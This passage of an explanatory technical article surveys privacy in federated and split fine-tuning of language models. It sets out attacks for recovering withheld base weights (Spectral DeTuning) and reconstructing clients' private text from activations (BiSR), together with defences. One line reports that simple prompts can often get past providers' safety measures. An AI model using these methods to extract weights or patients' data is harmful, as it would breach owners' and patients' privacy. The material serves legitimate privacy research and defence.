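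Each merged matrix is W + M, where W is the shared base matrix and M is that version's own correction, of rank at most r. Subtracting one version from another cancels W and leaves the difference of two corrections, whose rank is at most 2r. For a matrix 4,096 wide and LoRA of rank 8, two versions differ in at most 16 directions, while unrelated matrices would normally differ in all 4,096. The attacker therefore looks for a single matrix W whose difference from every version has rank at most r.

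The method, Spectral DeTuning, finds it by repeated guessing:

1. Take the average of all the versions as the first guess for W.
2. Subtract the guess from each version and keep only the r largest components of the difference. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, splits a matrix into such components and sorts them by size. The result is an estimate of that version's correction.
3. Subtract each estimated correction from its version, average what is left, and use this as the next guess.

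Suppose three hospitals hold versions of a 3 × 3 diagonal matrix, each with a rank-one correction that adds 9 to one entry.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True base | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Version A | 19 | 20 | 30 |
| Version B | 10 | 29 | 30 |
| Version C | 10 | 20 | 39 |
| First guess | 13 | 23 | 33 |
| Second guess | 11 | 21 | 31 |
| Third guess | 10.33 | 20.33 | 30.33 |

Version A differs from the first guess by 6, −3 and −3. A rank-one correction can account for only one of these differences, so the attacker keeps the 6 and subtracts it from A, which turns 19 into 13. Doing the same for B and C and averaging the results gives 11, 21 and 31. Each round cuts the error to a third. In this example, the hospitals could also recover each value by taking the one on which two of the three versions agree. That wouldn't work with real LoRA corrections, which change nearly every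 entry and can be identified only by their low rank.

Horwitz and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier (ViT), the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model Mistral-7B. The table lists errors as exponents of ten, so −5 means a mean squared error of 0.00001.

| Base model | Tuned versions used | Error of a plain average | Error of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
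| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned on conversations | 12 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, then tuned on preferences | 8 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The Stable Diffusion versions came from a public marketplace, so the attack doesn't depend on laboratory conditions. It needs no training data and never runs the model. Horwitz and colleagues recovered Mistral's weights in under five minutes on a cluster of ordinary desktop graphics cards. The attacker doesn't need to know the adapters' ranks in advance, because they can be worked out from the ranks of the differences between versions. The same check also identifies a version that comes from a different base model.

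The attack needs several versions, so one hospital with one merged model can't use it, but a dozen customers who compared files could. It also doesn't cover full fine-tuning, where the corrections needn't have a low rank. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence. *LoREnc* has since proposed one, which strips the strongest components from the base weights before they reach a device. In tests against Spectral DeTuning, the recovered weights stayed far from the true ones even when the attacker had many adapters, though this is experimental evidence and not a cryptographic guarantee.

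For a company worried about competitors, the attack probably adds little to the loss, because each merged model is already a complete, working product. Recovering the base matters more if the company withheld it for safety reasons or charges separately for each tuned version. It could also hurt the hospitals, because attackers who know W can subtract it from a merged model to isolate what tuning on one hospital's notes changed. Guo and colleagues' attack on emails benefited from a similar comparison between two successive versions of a shared model.

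### The argument for open weights

A base model that anyone can download doesn't need to be protected. Agrawal and Mayer (2025) argue in *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open Models* that federated projects should use such models by default.

They were responding to a growing number of methods for federated tuning of models that clients can reach only through a provider's interface. Without the weights, a client can still estimate a gradient by trial and error. In the two-layer example, suppose the company lets the hospital choose c and returns the output. With c = 0 the loss is 8, and with c = 0.01 it is about 7.88, so the slope is close to −12, the same gradient as before. This approach requires an extra query for every trained value, which is impractical for an adapter with millions of values. Methods such as FedBPT therefore tune a small set of prompt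 values placed before the text. Others, such as FedTextGrad, have clients revise a prompt in plain words, and the server merges their revisions.

Agrawal and Mayer object mainly that the provider receives the client's text with every query. The hospital would be running a federated protocol to keep its notes in-house, yet still sending them to the company. The provider also decides which tuning methods to offer and whom to serve, and clients can't be sure what hidden instructions it adds to their prompts.

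With open weights, clients can use any tuning method and choose their own defences. An institution can afford the hardware. Agrawal and Mayer cite results in which LoRA training of compressed models needed about 5 gigabytes of graphics memory for 7 billion parameters and less than 48 gigabytes for 65 billion.

They distinguish open weights from a fully open licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, whereas Mistral-7B comes with almost no restrictions. A restrictive licence doesn't endanger the training data, but it limits what the clients can do with the tuned model. Whether the developer published its pretraining data makes no real difference to federated tuning.

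Open weights don't solve data privacy, as Agrawal and Mayer acknowledge. Clients who train the model themselves face more threats, including gradient inversion, membership inference and sabotage by other clients. Publishing the base weights also doesn't protect the adapter that the hospitals train together.

Agrawal and Mayer concede that proprietary models often perform better than open ones, though they consider the best open models extremely close. With a hosted model, the hospital also doesn't have to buy hardware or maintain software, and the provider handles updates, safety measures and some legal compliance. The provider has invested heavily and wants to keep what it built. Agrawal and Mayer reply that free software now makes private hosting much easier, and that simple prompts can often get past a provider's safety measures.

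Their privacy objection applies to remote hosting rather than to proprietary models. Apple's model was proprietary, but developers' examples stayed on their own machines because Apple had distributed the weights under a restrictive licence. The argument for open weights is strongest where a public model does the job well enough, and drafting discharge summaries may be such a case. Before negotiating with the company, the hospital can check this by tuning an open model on its own notes and having its doctors compare the two models' summaries of a few invented patients.

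## Offsite-tuning: sending a weakened copy of the model

If no open model is good enough, the hospital has to tune the company's model without holding all of it. In the two-layer example, the hospital guessed −3 for the missing weight, and training moved in the wrong direction. A closer guess does much less harm. Suppose the company keeps the true weight of 3 and gives the hospital 2.5 in its place. The hospital's first output is then 5, and its gradient for c is 2.5 × (5 − 10) = −12.5, close to the true −12. Training ends at c = 2, where the hospital's copy gives exactly 10. With the same c, the company's real model gives 12, which is 2 too high, compared with 4 too low before tuning.

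Offsite-tuning applies this idea to real models. In Xiao and colleagues' method, the model owner sends out a few original layers for training, along with an emulator, which is a compressed and weaker substitute for the rest of the model.

### The method

1. The model owner sets aside the first two and last two layers of its language model. These are the end layers. Everything between them is the middle.
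2. It makes the emulator by dropping layers from the middle at regular intervals, always keeping the middle's own first and last layers.
3. If it has the computing power, it trains the emulator to behave more like the full middle.
4. It sends the end layers and the emulator to the data owner.
5. The data owner trains the end layers on its private examples, leaves the emulator frozen, and returns only the end layers.
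6. The model owner plugs the tuned end layers into the original model, around the full middle.

OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, has 24 layers. The emulator keeps 8 of the middle 20, which under the paper's rule are layers 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 16, 19 and 22. The hospital would therefore work with a 12-layer model and train four of its layers.

A language model can still work after some of its layers are removed because each layer only adds a correction to the vectors that pass through it. In *CRaSh*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2023) compared the layers of OPT and LLaMA models and found that, from about the fifth layer on, each layer's output closely resembled its neighbour's.

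The optional third step is a form of distillation. Let xᵢ be the vectors that the first end layers produce for the i-th of N pieces of ordinary text, E the full middle and E* the emulator. The owner adjusts the emulator to minimise

L = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖E*(xᵢ) − E(xᵢ)‖²

Xiao and colleagues did this with one thirtieth of the Pile, a large public text collection. They also tried two standard ways of compressing the middle: removing its smallest weights and storing each weight in fewer bits. With both methods, the tuned emulator was almost as good as the plugged-in model, so the owner would have given away a working product. Dropping layers weakened the emulator more, which made it a better way to protect the owner's model.

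### Three conditions for success

Xiao and colleagues set three conditions:

- The plugged-in model must beat the untuned one. Otherwise tuning was pointless.
- The plugged-in model must beat the tuned emulator. Otherwise the data owner could simply keep the emulator.
- The plugged-in model must come close to a fully tuned one. Otherwise the data owner pays too much for privacy.

The table shows perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where lower is better.

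| Version of OPT-1.3B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Full model, untuned | 31.48 |
| Emulator with end layers, untuned | 38.55 |
| Emulator with end layers, tuned | 15.54 |
| Full model with the tuned end layers plugged in | 13.15 |
| Full model, fully tuned | 12.52 |

All three conditions hold. Full tuning lowers perplexity by 18.96 points, and offsite-tuning lowers it by 18.33, or 97% as much. But a hospital that never returned the end layers would already have a model with a perplexity of 15.54, which represents 84% of the improvement from full tuning. The second condition requires the plugged-in model to be better but doesn't specify by how much, and a customer might well decide that lowering perplexity by another 2.39 points isn't worth paying for.

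The hospital also can't test the plugged-in model during training, so Xiao and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best emulator performance, as a real data owner would have to.

Offsite-tuning also makes training faster and reduces the memory it needs. Full tuning of GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, took 39.9 gigabytes of memory. LoRA alone took 17.1, since it still loads the whole model. Offsite-tuning with LoRA on the end layers took 7.2 and ran 6.5 times as fast as full tuning. But Xiao and colleagues concede that an emulator with about a third of the middle layers would still be huge for a model like GPT-3. The full model takes up 350 gigabytes, so the emulator would take up more than 100.

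### How much the company gives away

The second condition is the paper's only argument for weight privacy. It concerns how well the emulator works, not how many of the owner's weights it contains. The next table adds the layer counts, calculated from the paper's settings.

| Model | Layers | End layers sent | Middle layers sent | Share of layers sent | Perplexity, tuned emulator | Perplexity, plugged in |
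|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, distilled | 48 | 4 | 16 | 42% | 17.64 | 14.94 |
| OPT-1.3B, distilled | 24 | 4 | 8 | 50% | 15.54 | 13.15 |
| OPT-6.7B, not distilled | 32 | 4 | 18 | 69% | 13.48 | 10.78 |
| BLOOM-7.1B, not distilled | 30 | 4 | 12 | 53% | 22.40 | 14.58 |

Without distillation, the emulator's layers are exact copies. The data owner in the OPT-6.7B experiment therefore receives 22 of the model's 32 original layers.

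Distillation changes the emulator's weights so that they no longer match the owner's, but it also makes the emulator a better imitation of the original model. Without distillation, the plugged-in model had a perplexity of 19.69 after offsite tuning, only slightly better than GPT2-XL's 20.44 before tuning. Distillation lowered the plugged-in model's perplexity to 14.94. It also made the emulator that the owner sends out more useful, lowering its perplexity after tuning from 30.48 to 17.64 and narrowing the gap between the two models from 10.79 points to 2.70.

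OPT-6.7B's emulator does look weak on other tests. After tuning, it averaged 35.6% on eight question-answering datasets, compared with 48.5% for the untuned full model and 53.0% for the full model with the tuned layers plugged in. But these scores assume that the data owner trains only the end layers on the task. A data owner could also unfreeze the emulator and train it on public text, so that its remaining layers adjust to the gaps between them. The company's own distillation repairs the emulator in a similar way, and it worked well for GPT2-XL. This would be harder for the hospital, because it can't compare its results with the original middle layers.

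On image classification, the tuned emulator performs almost as well as the full model with the tuned layers plugged in. Xiao and colleagues tested two models with about a billion parameters each, CLIP and EVA, on six datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, CLIP's tuned emulator scored 90.47% and the plugged-in model 91.00%. The gap was below one percentage point for both models on every dataset. They suggest that large and small models hardly differ on such easy tasks, and expect wider gaps on harder ones. That is plausible, but a customer with an easy task could simply use the emulator and would have no reason to return the end layers.

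### Making a better emulator

Later methods try to improve the plugged-in model while keeping the emulator weak. Zhang and colleagues group neighbouring layers that behave alike, keep one layer from each group, and repeat it in place of the others. This requires no extra training.

*ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) measures how much each layer matters. It repeatedly replaces half of the layers with "harmonizers", small networks that imitate a missing layer, and checks the loss on held-out text. If a combination beats the average, it rates the layers that were kept as more important. The data owner then trains the four most important layers, one from each quarter of the model, and harmonizers replace the least important ones. In the remaining layers, ScaleOT keeps only the strongest components of the attention matrices. This compression hurts the emulator much more than the plugged-in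 model.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, drop no layers at all. They go back to what the emulator is for, which is to give the end layers roughly the right gradients. Compressing a weight matrix w changes it by some error δ, and they score each possible error:

score(δ) = ‖Hδ‖₁ − λ · (g · δ)

Here g is the gradient of the loss for those weights, and H contains the loss's second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes with the weights. The first term estimates how much the compression would distort the gradients. The second estimates how much it would raise the emulator's loss, and λ controls how much this second term counts. A low score means the emulator still guides training well but gives poor answers. GradOT chooses the cuts with the lowest scores, removing components from the attention matrices and channels from the feed-forward networks, the other main part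 of each layer.

The table compares the methods on OPT-1.3B by average accuracy on the same eight question-answering datasets. The untuned full model scored 42.5% and the fully tuned one 49.9%.

| Method | Tuned emulator | Plugged in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dropping, no distillation | 43.2% | 46.5% | 3.3 |
| Regular dropping, distilled | 46.6% | 49.0% | 2.4 |
| CRaSh | 43.6% | 48.4% | 4.8 |
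| ScaleOT | 46.2% | 49.9% | 3.7 |
| GradOT | 45.0% | 49.8% | 4.8 |

ScaleOT and GradOT nearly match full tuning, and they leave a wider performance gap between the weakened copy and the full model than the original method with distillation does. GradOT is also much faster to prepare. For OPT-1.3B, Yao and colleagues report preparation times of 60 hours for the original method with distillation, 5 hours for ScaleOT and about 10 minutes for GradOT. For LLaMA-7B, ScaleOT took 57 hours and GradOT took less than two.

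Every tuned emulator in the table nevertheless beats the untuned full model. The hospital would have a model that does its task better than the one the company was protecting. On LLaMA-7B, GradOT's tuned emulator averaged 52.1% and the untuned full model 49.8%, but in this case the lead comes entirely from WebQuestions, where the untuned model scored zero. On the other seven datasets, the emulator averaged 55.3% and the untuned model 56.9%.

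The newer methods also send out more of the model. By default, ScaleOT replaces only a quarter of the layers, which leaves 18 of OPT-1.3B's 24, compared with 12 in the original method. It compresses the attention matrices in most of these layers but leaves the feed-forward networks unchanged, which hold about two thirds of an OPT layer's weights. GradOT's emulators keep 60% of the middle layers' parameters for OPT-1.3B and 70% for the 7-billion-parameter models. Both papers equate model privacy with the accuracy gap, and both methods improve on the original by that measure, but either would be worse for an owner worried about exposing the model's exact weights.

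### Could someone rebuild the rest?

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully shown that their method avoids leaking the model or the data. They call for research on whether an attacker could reconstruct the full model from the emulator and the end layers. There seems to be no published attack of this kind, but that is weak reassurance because the researchers who later studied emulators measured accuracy and didn't attempt any reconstruction.

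The closest evidence comes from models with some public layers and some hidden ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs*, found the hidden layers vulnerable to recovery attacks, in which the attacker distils replacements for them. Hiding the bottom layers, those nearest the input, was the best defence. Offsite-tuning always sends out the bottom layers, because training both ends of the model works much better than training only one.

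A hospital that tried such an attack would start much closer to its goal than someone distilling a model from nothing. It knows the end layers exactly, because it trained them, and it has a rough version of the middle layers. If the company then lets it use the plugged-in model, the hospital can train its emulator to give the same answers. This would take many queries and a lot of computing, and it would produce a functional copy of the model, not the original weights.

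Zhang and colleagues in effect tested filling each gap with a copy of the layer next to it, which needs less computation and is plausible because neighbouring layers are similar. On OPT-1.3B, repeating the retained layers raised the tuned emulator's average only from 43.2% to 43.6%. Dropped layers evidently contribute something that repeating their neighbours can't supply.

Customers could also pool their emulators to get more of the model's layers. Suppose the company sends one hospital an undistilled OPT-1.3B emulator with 8 middle layers and another hospital one with 10. Regular dropping keeps partly different layers in each, so together the hospitals would hold 12 of the 20 middle layers, or 16 of the model's 24 layers once the four end layers are included. The company can prevent this by sending everyone the same emulator, or by making sure the smaller emulators contain only layers that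 are also in the largest one.

### What the company learns about the patients

The patients' notes stay in the hospital, but the company gets back layers trained on them. Like any trained parameters, those layers can contain memorised text, and offsite-tuning provides no formal bound on how much.

The company is well placed to look for it. It has the complete plugged-in model, which it can prompt without limit, and the original end layers, so it can compare each word's probability before and after tuning, as Guo and colleagues' attacker did. If it has similar notes, it can also attempt membership inference. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual technique, in which an auditor trains a "shadow" model in the same way on different examples and uses it as a reference for the real one.

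Reconstructing the notes directly from the returned weights would be harder. The hospital does return the two layers whose gradients DAGER uses, but only once, after training on all 30,000 notes, which is far outside DAGER's range. The optimiser that Xiao and colleagues used also rescales each gradient entry separately, which would disturb the pattern DAGER relies on. The first protection would be much weaker for someone who tunes a model on a few dozen personal emails, another use that Xiao and colleagues suggest.

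Offsite-tuning allows the hospital to apply differential privacy per patient on its own machines before it returns anything. But the noise would add to the error from the emulator, and Xiao and colleagues did not test the combination.

A bigger problem arises after training. Only the company has the finished model, so the hospital must send the company each new patient's notes to get a discharge summary. Xiao and colleagues list personalised medical reports among the uses of their method, but they leave privacy during use to other techniques, such as computing on encrypted data. Without such a technique, the company sees every new patient's notes, even though offsite-tuning protects the 30,000 notes used for training.

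### FedProxy: training the whole stand-in

FedProxy, by Fan and colleagues, extends offsite-tuning to several data owners. Every client receives the same smaller model, the proxy, and tunes all of it with LoRA, rather than tuning only the end layers around a frozen emulator. The server makes the proxy by running public text through the original model and removing the layers whose output differs least in direction from their input. In the main experiments, the proxy keeps half of the model, about 3.5 billion parameters for Llama 2 7B.

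Training then runs in rounds, as in ordinary federated learning. Simple averaging works badly when clients have very different data, because one client's change to a weight can cancel another's. For each weight, FedProxy's server therefore averages only the changes in the dominant direction. If neither direction clearly dominates, the server leaves the weight unchanged. When training ends, the server replaces the matching layers in the full model with the tuned ones.

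Fan and colleagues tested this with four clients that held parts of the same dataset. The table shows average accuracy on four question-answering datasets and on four tasks from GLUE, a benchmark with tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive.

| Version | Llama 2 7B, questions | Llama 2 7B, GLUE | Mistral-7B, questions | Mistral-7B, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, untuned | 46.0% | 54.9% | 60.2% | 72.9% |
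| Proxy, untuned | 22.4% | 52.1% | 25.1% | 44.2% |
| Proxy, tuned | 42.6% | 86.0% | 47.1% | 85.6% |
| Full model with the tuned proxy plugged in | 59.4% | 80.4% | 66.9% | 84.5% |
| Full model, tuned on pooled data | 65.9% | 88.6% | 69.4% | 90.7% |

FedProxy easily beats offsite-tuning in these tests. With a similarly sized emulator, offsite-tuning raised Llama 2's question-answering score only from 46.0% to 47.0%, and its GLUE score from 54.9% to 55.4%. This falls far short of the third of Xiao and colleagues' conditions. Fan and colleagues had no incentive to optimize a rival method, and they used different tasks, but the result suggests that near-lossless offsite-tuning is hard to reproduce outside the original settings.

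Fan and colleagues say that protecting the model refers to reducing direct exposure of the owner's model "rather than to formal cryptographic or information-theoretic guarantees." As evidence, they point out that the untuned proxy is much weaker than the untuned full model.

The tuned proxy is the more relevant comparison because clients have it when training ends. On GLUE, it beats the plugged-in model for both Llama 2 and Mistral, so FedProxy fails the second condition there. On the question-answering datasets, the plugged-in model scores 17 to 20 points higher. How much the company withholds therefore depends on the customer's task. A hospital that wants to sort notes into categories could keep using the proxy without needing the full model. Drafting discharge summaries is probably closer to question answering, where the full model is still clearly better.

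FedProxy's gains also require giving up some data privacy. In offsite-tuning, the hospital sends trained weights once, while with FedProxy it sends an update every round, and each update contains about four times as many values as in a federated version of offsite-tuning. The server must also see each client's update separately to find where the updates conflict, so three hospitals that chose FedProxy to satisfy the company could not use ordinary secure aggregation.

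## Split fine-tuning: dividing the layers between the parties

Offsite-tuning and FedProxy give the hospital a stand-in for the layers that the company keeps. In split learning, the company runs those layers on its own machines whenever the hospital needs them. The hospital then trains with the real model and gets exact gradients, but it has to send the company values computed from every note.

In a split version of the earlier two-layer example, the hospital holds the first layer, (2 + c)·x, and the company holds the second, which has a weight of 3. For x = 1, the hospital computes h = 2 and sends it to the company with the correct output, 10. The company multiplies h by 3 to get 6, computes a gradient of −12 at h, and sends the gradient back. The hospital then raises c to 0.6, the same update it would have made if it held both layers.

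But the company supplied the first layer and knows that its weight started at 2, so it can divide h by 2 to find the private input, x = 1. After the update, the hospital sends 2.6, and dividing by 2 gives 1.3. This estimate is slightly wrong, but an attacker trying to identify a word only needs an estimate that is closer to the right word than to any other.

### How the parties divide the model

*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to split a model. In one, the two-part split, the client runs the first layers, and the server runs the rest and computes the loss, which requires the correct answers. For a language model, the correct answer at each position is the next token of the text, so a hospital training on its notes would have to send their text to the server.

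A three-part or U-shaped split avoids this by leaving the last layers with the client as well. One training step then works as follows:

1. The client runs its text through the first layers and sends the server the resulting activations, one vector per token.
2. The server runs these vectors through the middle layers and returns the result.
3. The client runs the last layers, compares the predictions with the true next tokens, and sends back the gradient at the point where the middle layers end.
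4. The server carries this gradient back through the middle layers and returns the gradient at the point where they begin.
5. The client updates its own layers. The server can train the middle layers too or leave them frozen.

This doubles the traffic of a two-part split, because activations and gradients each cross the network twice. For Llama 2 7B at two bytes per value, the vectors for a 500-token note take up about 4 megabytes, so the four crossings move about 16 megabytes. One pass over the hospital's 30,000 notes would move about 490 gigabytes. Shi and colleagues measured between 13 and 326 gigabytes for split tuning of OPT-1.3B on four datasets, compared with 3.5 gigabytes for offsite-tuning.

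In return, the company gives away much less of its model. In Shi and colleagues' set-up, the client holds the first two and last two of OPT-1.3B's 24 layers, while the original offsite-tuning method sends out 12. The client's layers are exact originals, but they are useless without the middle layers. The hospital therefore needs the company's server to generate each word of a discharge summary, so the company can charge for each use or cut the hospital off.

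The client sees the inputs and outputs of the middle layers. If those layers only multiplied their input by a single weight, an input of 2 and an output of 6 would reveal that the weight is 3. Real middle layers have billions of weights, so the client would have to train an imitation on many such pairs, a process called distillation. Activations can also be enough to copy a small adapter.

Several hospitals can take turns, each passing its tuned layers to the next, or they can train in parallel and have a server average their layers. Liu and colleagues call the parallel version split federated learning.

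### Reading text from activations

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, showed that an honest-but-curious server can reconstruct most of a client's text from a U-shaped split. Their attack, BiSR, assumes that the server knows the original weights of the client's layers but not how tuning has changed them. This is realistic when the company supplied the layers. The attack works because fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, which Chen and colleagues call the "not-too-far" property. The server can therefore use its own copy of the original layers in place of the client's:

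1. **Train an inverter.** The server runs other text through the original first layers and trains a small network to guess the tokens from the activations.
2. **Make a draft.** It applies the inverter to the client's activations.
3. **Match the gradients.** The server knows which vectors it sent to the client's last layers and which gradient came back. It adjusts its guess at the correct answers until the original last layers produce nearly the same gradient. The answers are the client's text shifted by one token, so this corrects the draft.
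4. **Match the activations.** It adjusts the draft's embeddings until the original first layers turn them into vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the client's. It then looks up the nearest token for each embedding.

In split fine-tuning, the server receives a separate vector for each token, in order, whereas gradient inversion in ordinary federated learning has to recover data from gradients summed over the whole batch.

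Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models with LoRA on five kinds of text, in batches of two. They trained the inverter on news articles after replacing names, dates and similar details with random alternatives. The table shows ROUGE-L scores out of 100.

| Client's text | Llama 2 7B, inverter only | Llama 2 7B, full attack | GPT-2 large, full attack | ChatGLM3-6B, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
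| News articles | 95.7 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 100 |
| Wikipedia | 95.9 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 86.5 |
| School maths problems | 85.4 | 96.0 | 99.1 | 90.9 |
| Everyday physics questions | 82.8 | 95.8 | 92.6 | 99.7 |
| Programming tasks | 65.1 | 92.6 | 97.2 | 86.6 |

The company wouldn't need medical notes of its own to attack the hospital. An inverter trained on text with different names still recovered the names in the news articles. When Chen and colleagues masked the names in the training text instead, the inverter's score on those articles fell from about 96 to 74. It did worst on programming tasks, which look least like news, but the two matching steps closed most of that gap.

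Two experiments tested whether heavier tuning would protect the client. In the first, the client trained its layers on programming tasks for 24,000 steps before the attack, and BiSR scored 95, compared with 93 without this extra training. In the second, the client used Vicuna, which other developers had tuned from Llama 2, while the server had only Llama 2's original weights, and BiSR scored 96.

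Shi and colleagues ran versions of BiSR against OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, with similar results. The attack scored between 85 and 94 during tuning and between 83 and 93 when the client used the tuned model. Split learning therefore offers new patients little more protection than offsite-tuning, where the company receives their notes in plain text.

A low LoRA rank and large batches hinder attacks on ordinary federated updates but give little protection in split fine-tuning. The hospital sends activations at full width whatever the adapter's rank. Larger batches weaken BiSR's matching steps but don't change the inverter's accuracy, because the hospital still sends activations for every note.

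Keeping more layers at the client makes inversion harder, but it also gives the client more of the company's model. In the main experiments on Llama 2, the client already held 11 of the 32 layers.

### Noise, rounding and dishonest servers

The obvious defence is to make the activations less revealing before sending them. Chen and colleagues added random noise to Llama 2's activations and gave the attacker an inverter trained on several noise levels. With the least noise, the best version of BiSR scored 76 and the tuned model had a perplexity of 32. With the most noise, BiSR still scored 56, though perplexity reached 269, which makes the model useless. NoPeek, which trains the first layers to make their output less statistically dependent on the input, lowered BiSR's score on GPT-2 large from 81 to 33 as its strength increased, but perplexity rose from 5 to 93.

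Shi and colleagues had better results when they combined a variant of NoPeek with rounding most of the transmitted values to 8 bits. On OPT-1.3B, attack scores fell to between 28 and 41, accuracy dropped by at most 1.3 percentage points, and traffic shrank by about 70%. However, they describe training the attacker's inverter on the layers that the server handed out, without adjusting it for the defence. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests with noise, adjusting the inverter for the defence raised its score from 50 to 73. A determined company would therefore probably recover more than Shi and colleagues' figures suggest.

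*DualGuard*, a defence that Liu and colleagues discuss in their survey, targets the "not-too-far" property. The client first trains its layers to differ from the originals, then keeps them different during tuning. Making the layers differ deliberately is more promising than ordinary extra training, which didn't hinder BiSR.

Liu and colleagues also describe attacks by malicious servers. In feature-space hijacking, the server returns forged gradients that gradually train the client's first layers to produce activations the server can decode. To detect this, the client can occasionally submit examples with random labels and check whether the gradients react as expected. In a later attack, however, the server identifies these test examples and returns correct gradients for them. Researchers developed these methods mainly for conventional networks, and it is less clear how well they work on language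 models.

### A defence for several hospitals

*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a defence called PrivPair. The paper assumes that the server knows more than Chen and colleagues assume. The server averages the clients' first and last layers after each round, and Jin and colleagues assume that it also knows these layers after every local training step.

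Such a server can attack without an inverter by running its copy of the last layers on the output of the middle layers and reading off the predicted next tokens. The activations at each position reflect the true preceding words, so every prediction starts from the right context. Tuning makes this attack more accurate because it makes the model better at predicting the hospital's notes. On counselling conversations, the attack scored 65 to 71 on ROUGE-1 against an undefended client.

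Noise strong enough to stop the server from predicting the text would also stop the model from learning it. PrivPair avoids this conflict by adding two small networks that never leave the client. The first disguises the activations before the client sends them. If s is the original vector and f is this network's output, the client sends

s′ = s + f(s)

The second network uses the vectors that the server returns and the difference s′ − s to approximate the last layers' normal input. The client trains both networks together on public text. It trains the first to make the server's predictions diverge from the normal ones, while keeping the disguise one that the second can undo. As the model changes, the client occasionally retrains both networks briefly.

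The middle layers stay frozen, because training them on disguised input would make them worse at handling ordinary input. After tuning, the client discards the two networks, and the server has a complete model that works without them. This suits a company that wants to own the tuned model, but a hospital that uses it on the server must again send its notes there.

The table shows BiSR's ROUGE-1 score on the counselling conversations and the tuned models' accuracy in sorting customer requests, each first without PrivPair and then with it.

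| Model | BiSR score | Accuracy, banking requests | Accuracy, general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99 → 11 | 64.4% → 62.2% | 74.7% → 71.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99 → 27 | 70.9% → 66.4% | 83.6% → 79.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 95 → 18 | 77.9% → 75.9% | 89.4% → 87.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 100 → 27 | 76.9% → 75.1% | 86.7% → 87.6% |

PrivPair lowered accuracy by up to 4.5 points on these tasks and made almost no difference to the quality of the counselling replies. Accuracy was similar in a simulation with 64 clients. The main training loop ran 5% to 7% slower. Including the time to prepare the two networks, training took about 40% longer, but these runs lasted only 14 to 50 minutes, and preparation would be a smaller share of a longer run.

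The test of BiSR favoured the defence. Jin and colleagues trained its inverter on ordinary activations, reasoning that an attacker without the client's first network can't produce disguised examples to learn from. But the company would know the method, so it could train many such networks and then train an inverter to handle all of them, much as Chen and colleagues did with noise. If several hospitals share one pair of networks, as groups of clients did in the simulation, one dishonest member could also give the pair to the server.

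PrivPair doesn't cover the layers that clients upload for averaging, which Jin and colleagues leave to secure aggregation and differential privacy. The hospitals would need at least one of these, because DAGER uses the gradients of the first two layers.

### Splitting a model so that nobody can assemble it

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) splits models to protect the weights instead of the data. The paper comes from Pluralis Research, which works on training large models across many strangers' computers, whose owners would share the income from selling access. Anyone who obtained the full weights could use the model without paying, so each participant holds only one stage, a block of consecutive layers. But over months of training or use, a participant could copy every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names.

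Long and colleagues prevent this by changing the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model computes. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its vector by a matrix V, and the next begins by multiplying the result by U. The first participant picks a random matrix T with an inverse T⁻¹ and sends both to the second. They replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, then discard T. The product is the same as before:

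(VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU

In this 2 × 2 example, two successive transforms act on the input (1, 1). T₁ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and T₂, which swaps the two coordinates, has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

| Transforms so far | V | U | Vector passed between stages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (4, 3) |
| T₁ | (−2, 1), (−1, 0) | (−1, −1), (1, 0) | (−3, 1) | (4, 3) |
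| T₁ and T₂ | (1, −2), (0, −1) | (1, 0), (−1, −1) | (1, −3) | (4, 3) |

An attacker who copied V at the start and U after both transforms would get (−2, −3) instead of (4, 3). The attacker held the second stage when T₂ arrived and so can undo T₂, but the result, (2, −1), is still wrong. Combining the two copies correctly also requires knowing T₁. If only one transform separated the copies, the attacker would know enough to combine them, so newcomers must wait for two transforms before they join.

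A real T is far too large to guess, with 2,048 rows and columns for Llama 3.2 1B. The skip connections in language models, which carry each vector past a layer unchanged, also link the transforms at a stage's two ends, so an attacker can't fix one boundary at a time.

### What the transforms cost and how well they work

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. With 32-bit numbers, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. With 16-bit numbers, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable, but transforming a high-precision copy kept on disk solved the problem. For Llama, applying a transform every 30 seconds made the model about 3% slower and increased network traffic by 0.1% and graphics memory use by 10%.

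The transforms added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use. They barely changed the final loss of three sizes of GPT-2. These runs used Muon, a fairly new optimiser. Adam, which is more common, keeps a running average of squared gradients that the participants can't convert when the weights change.

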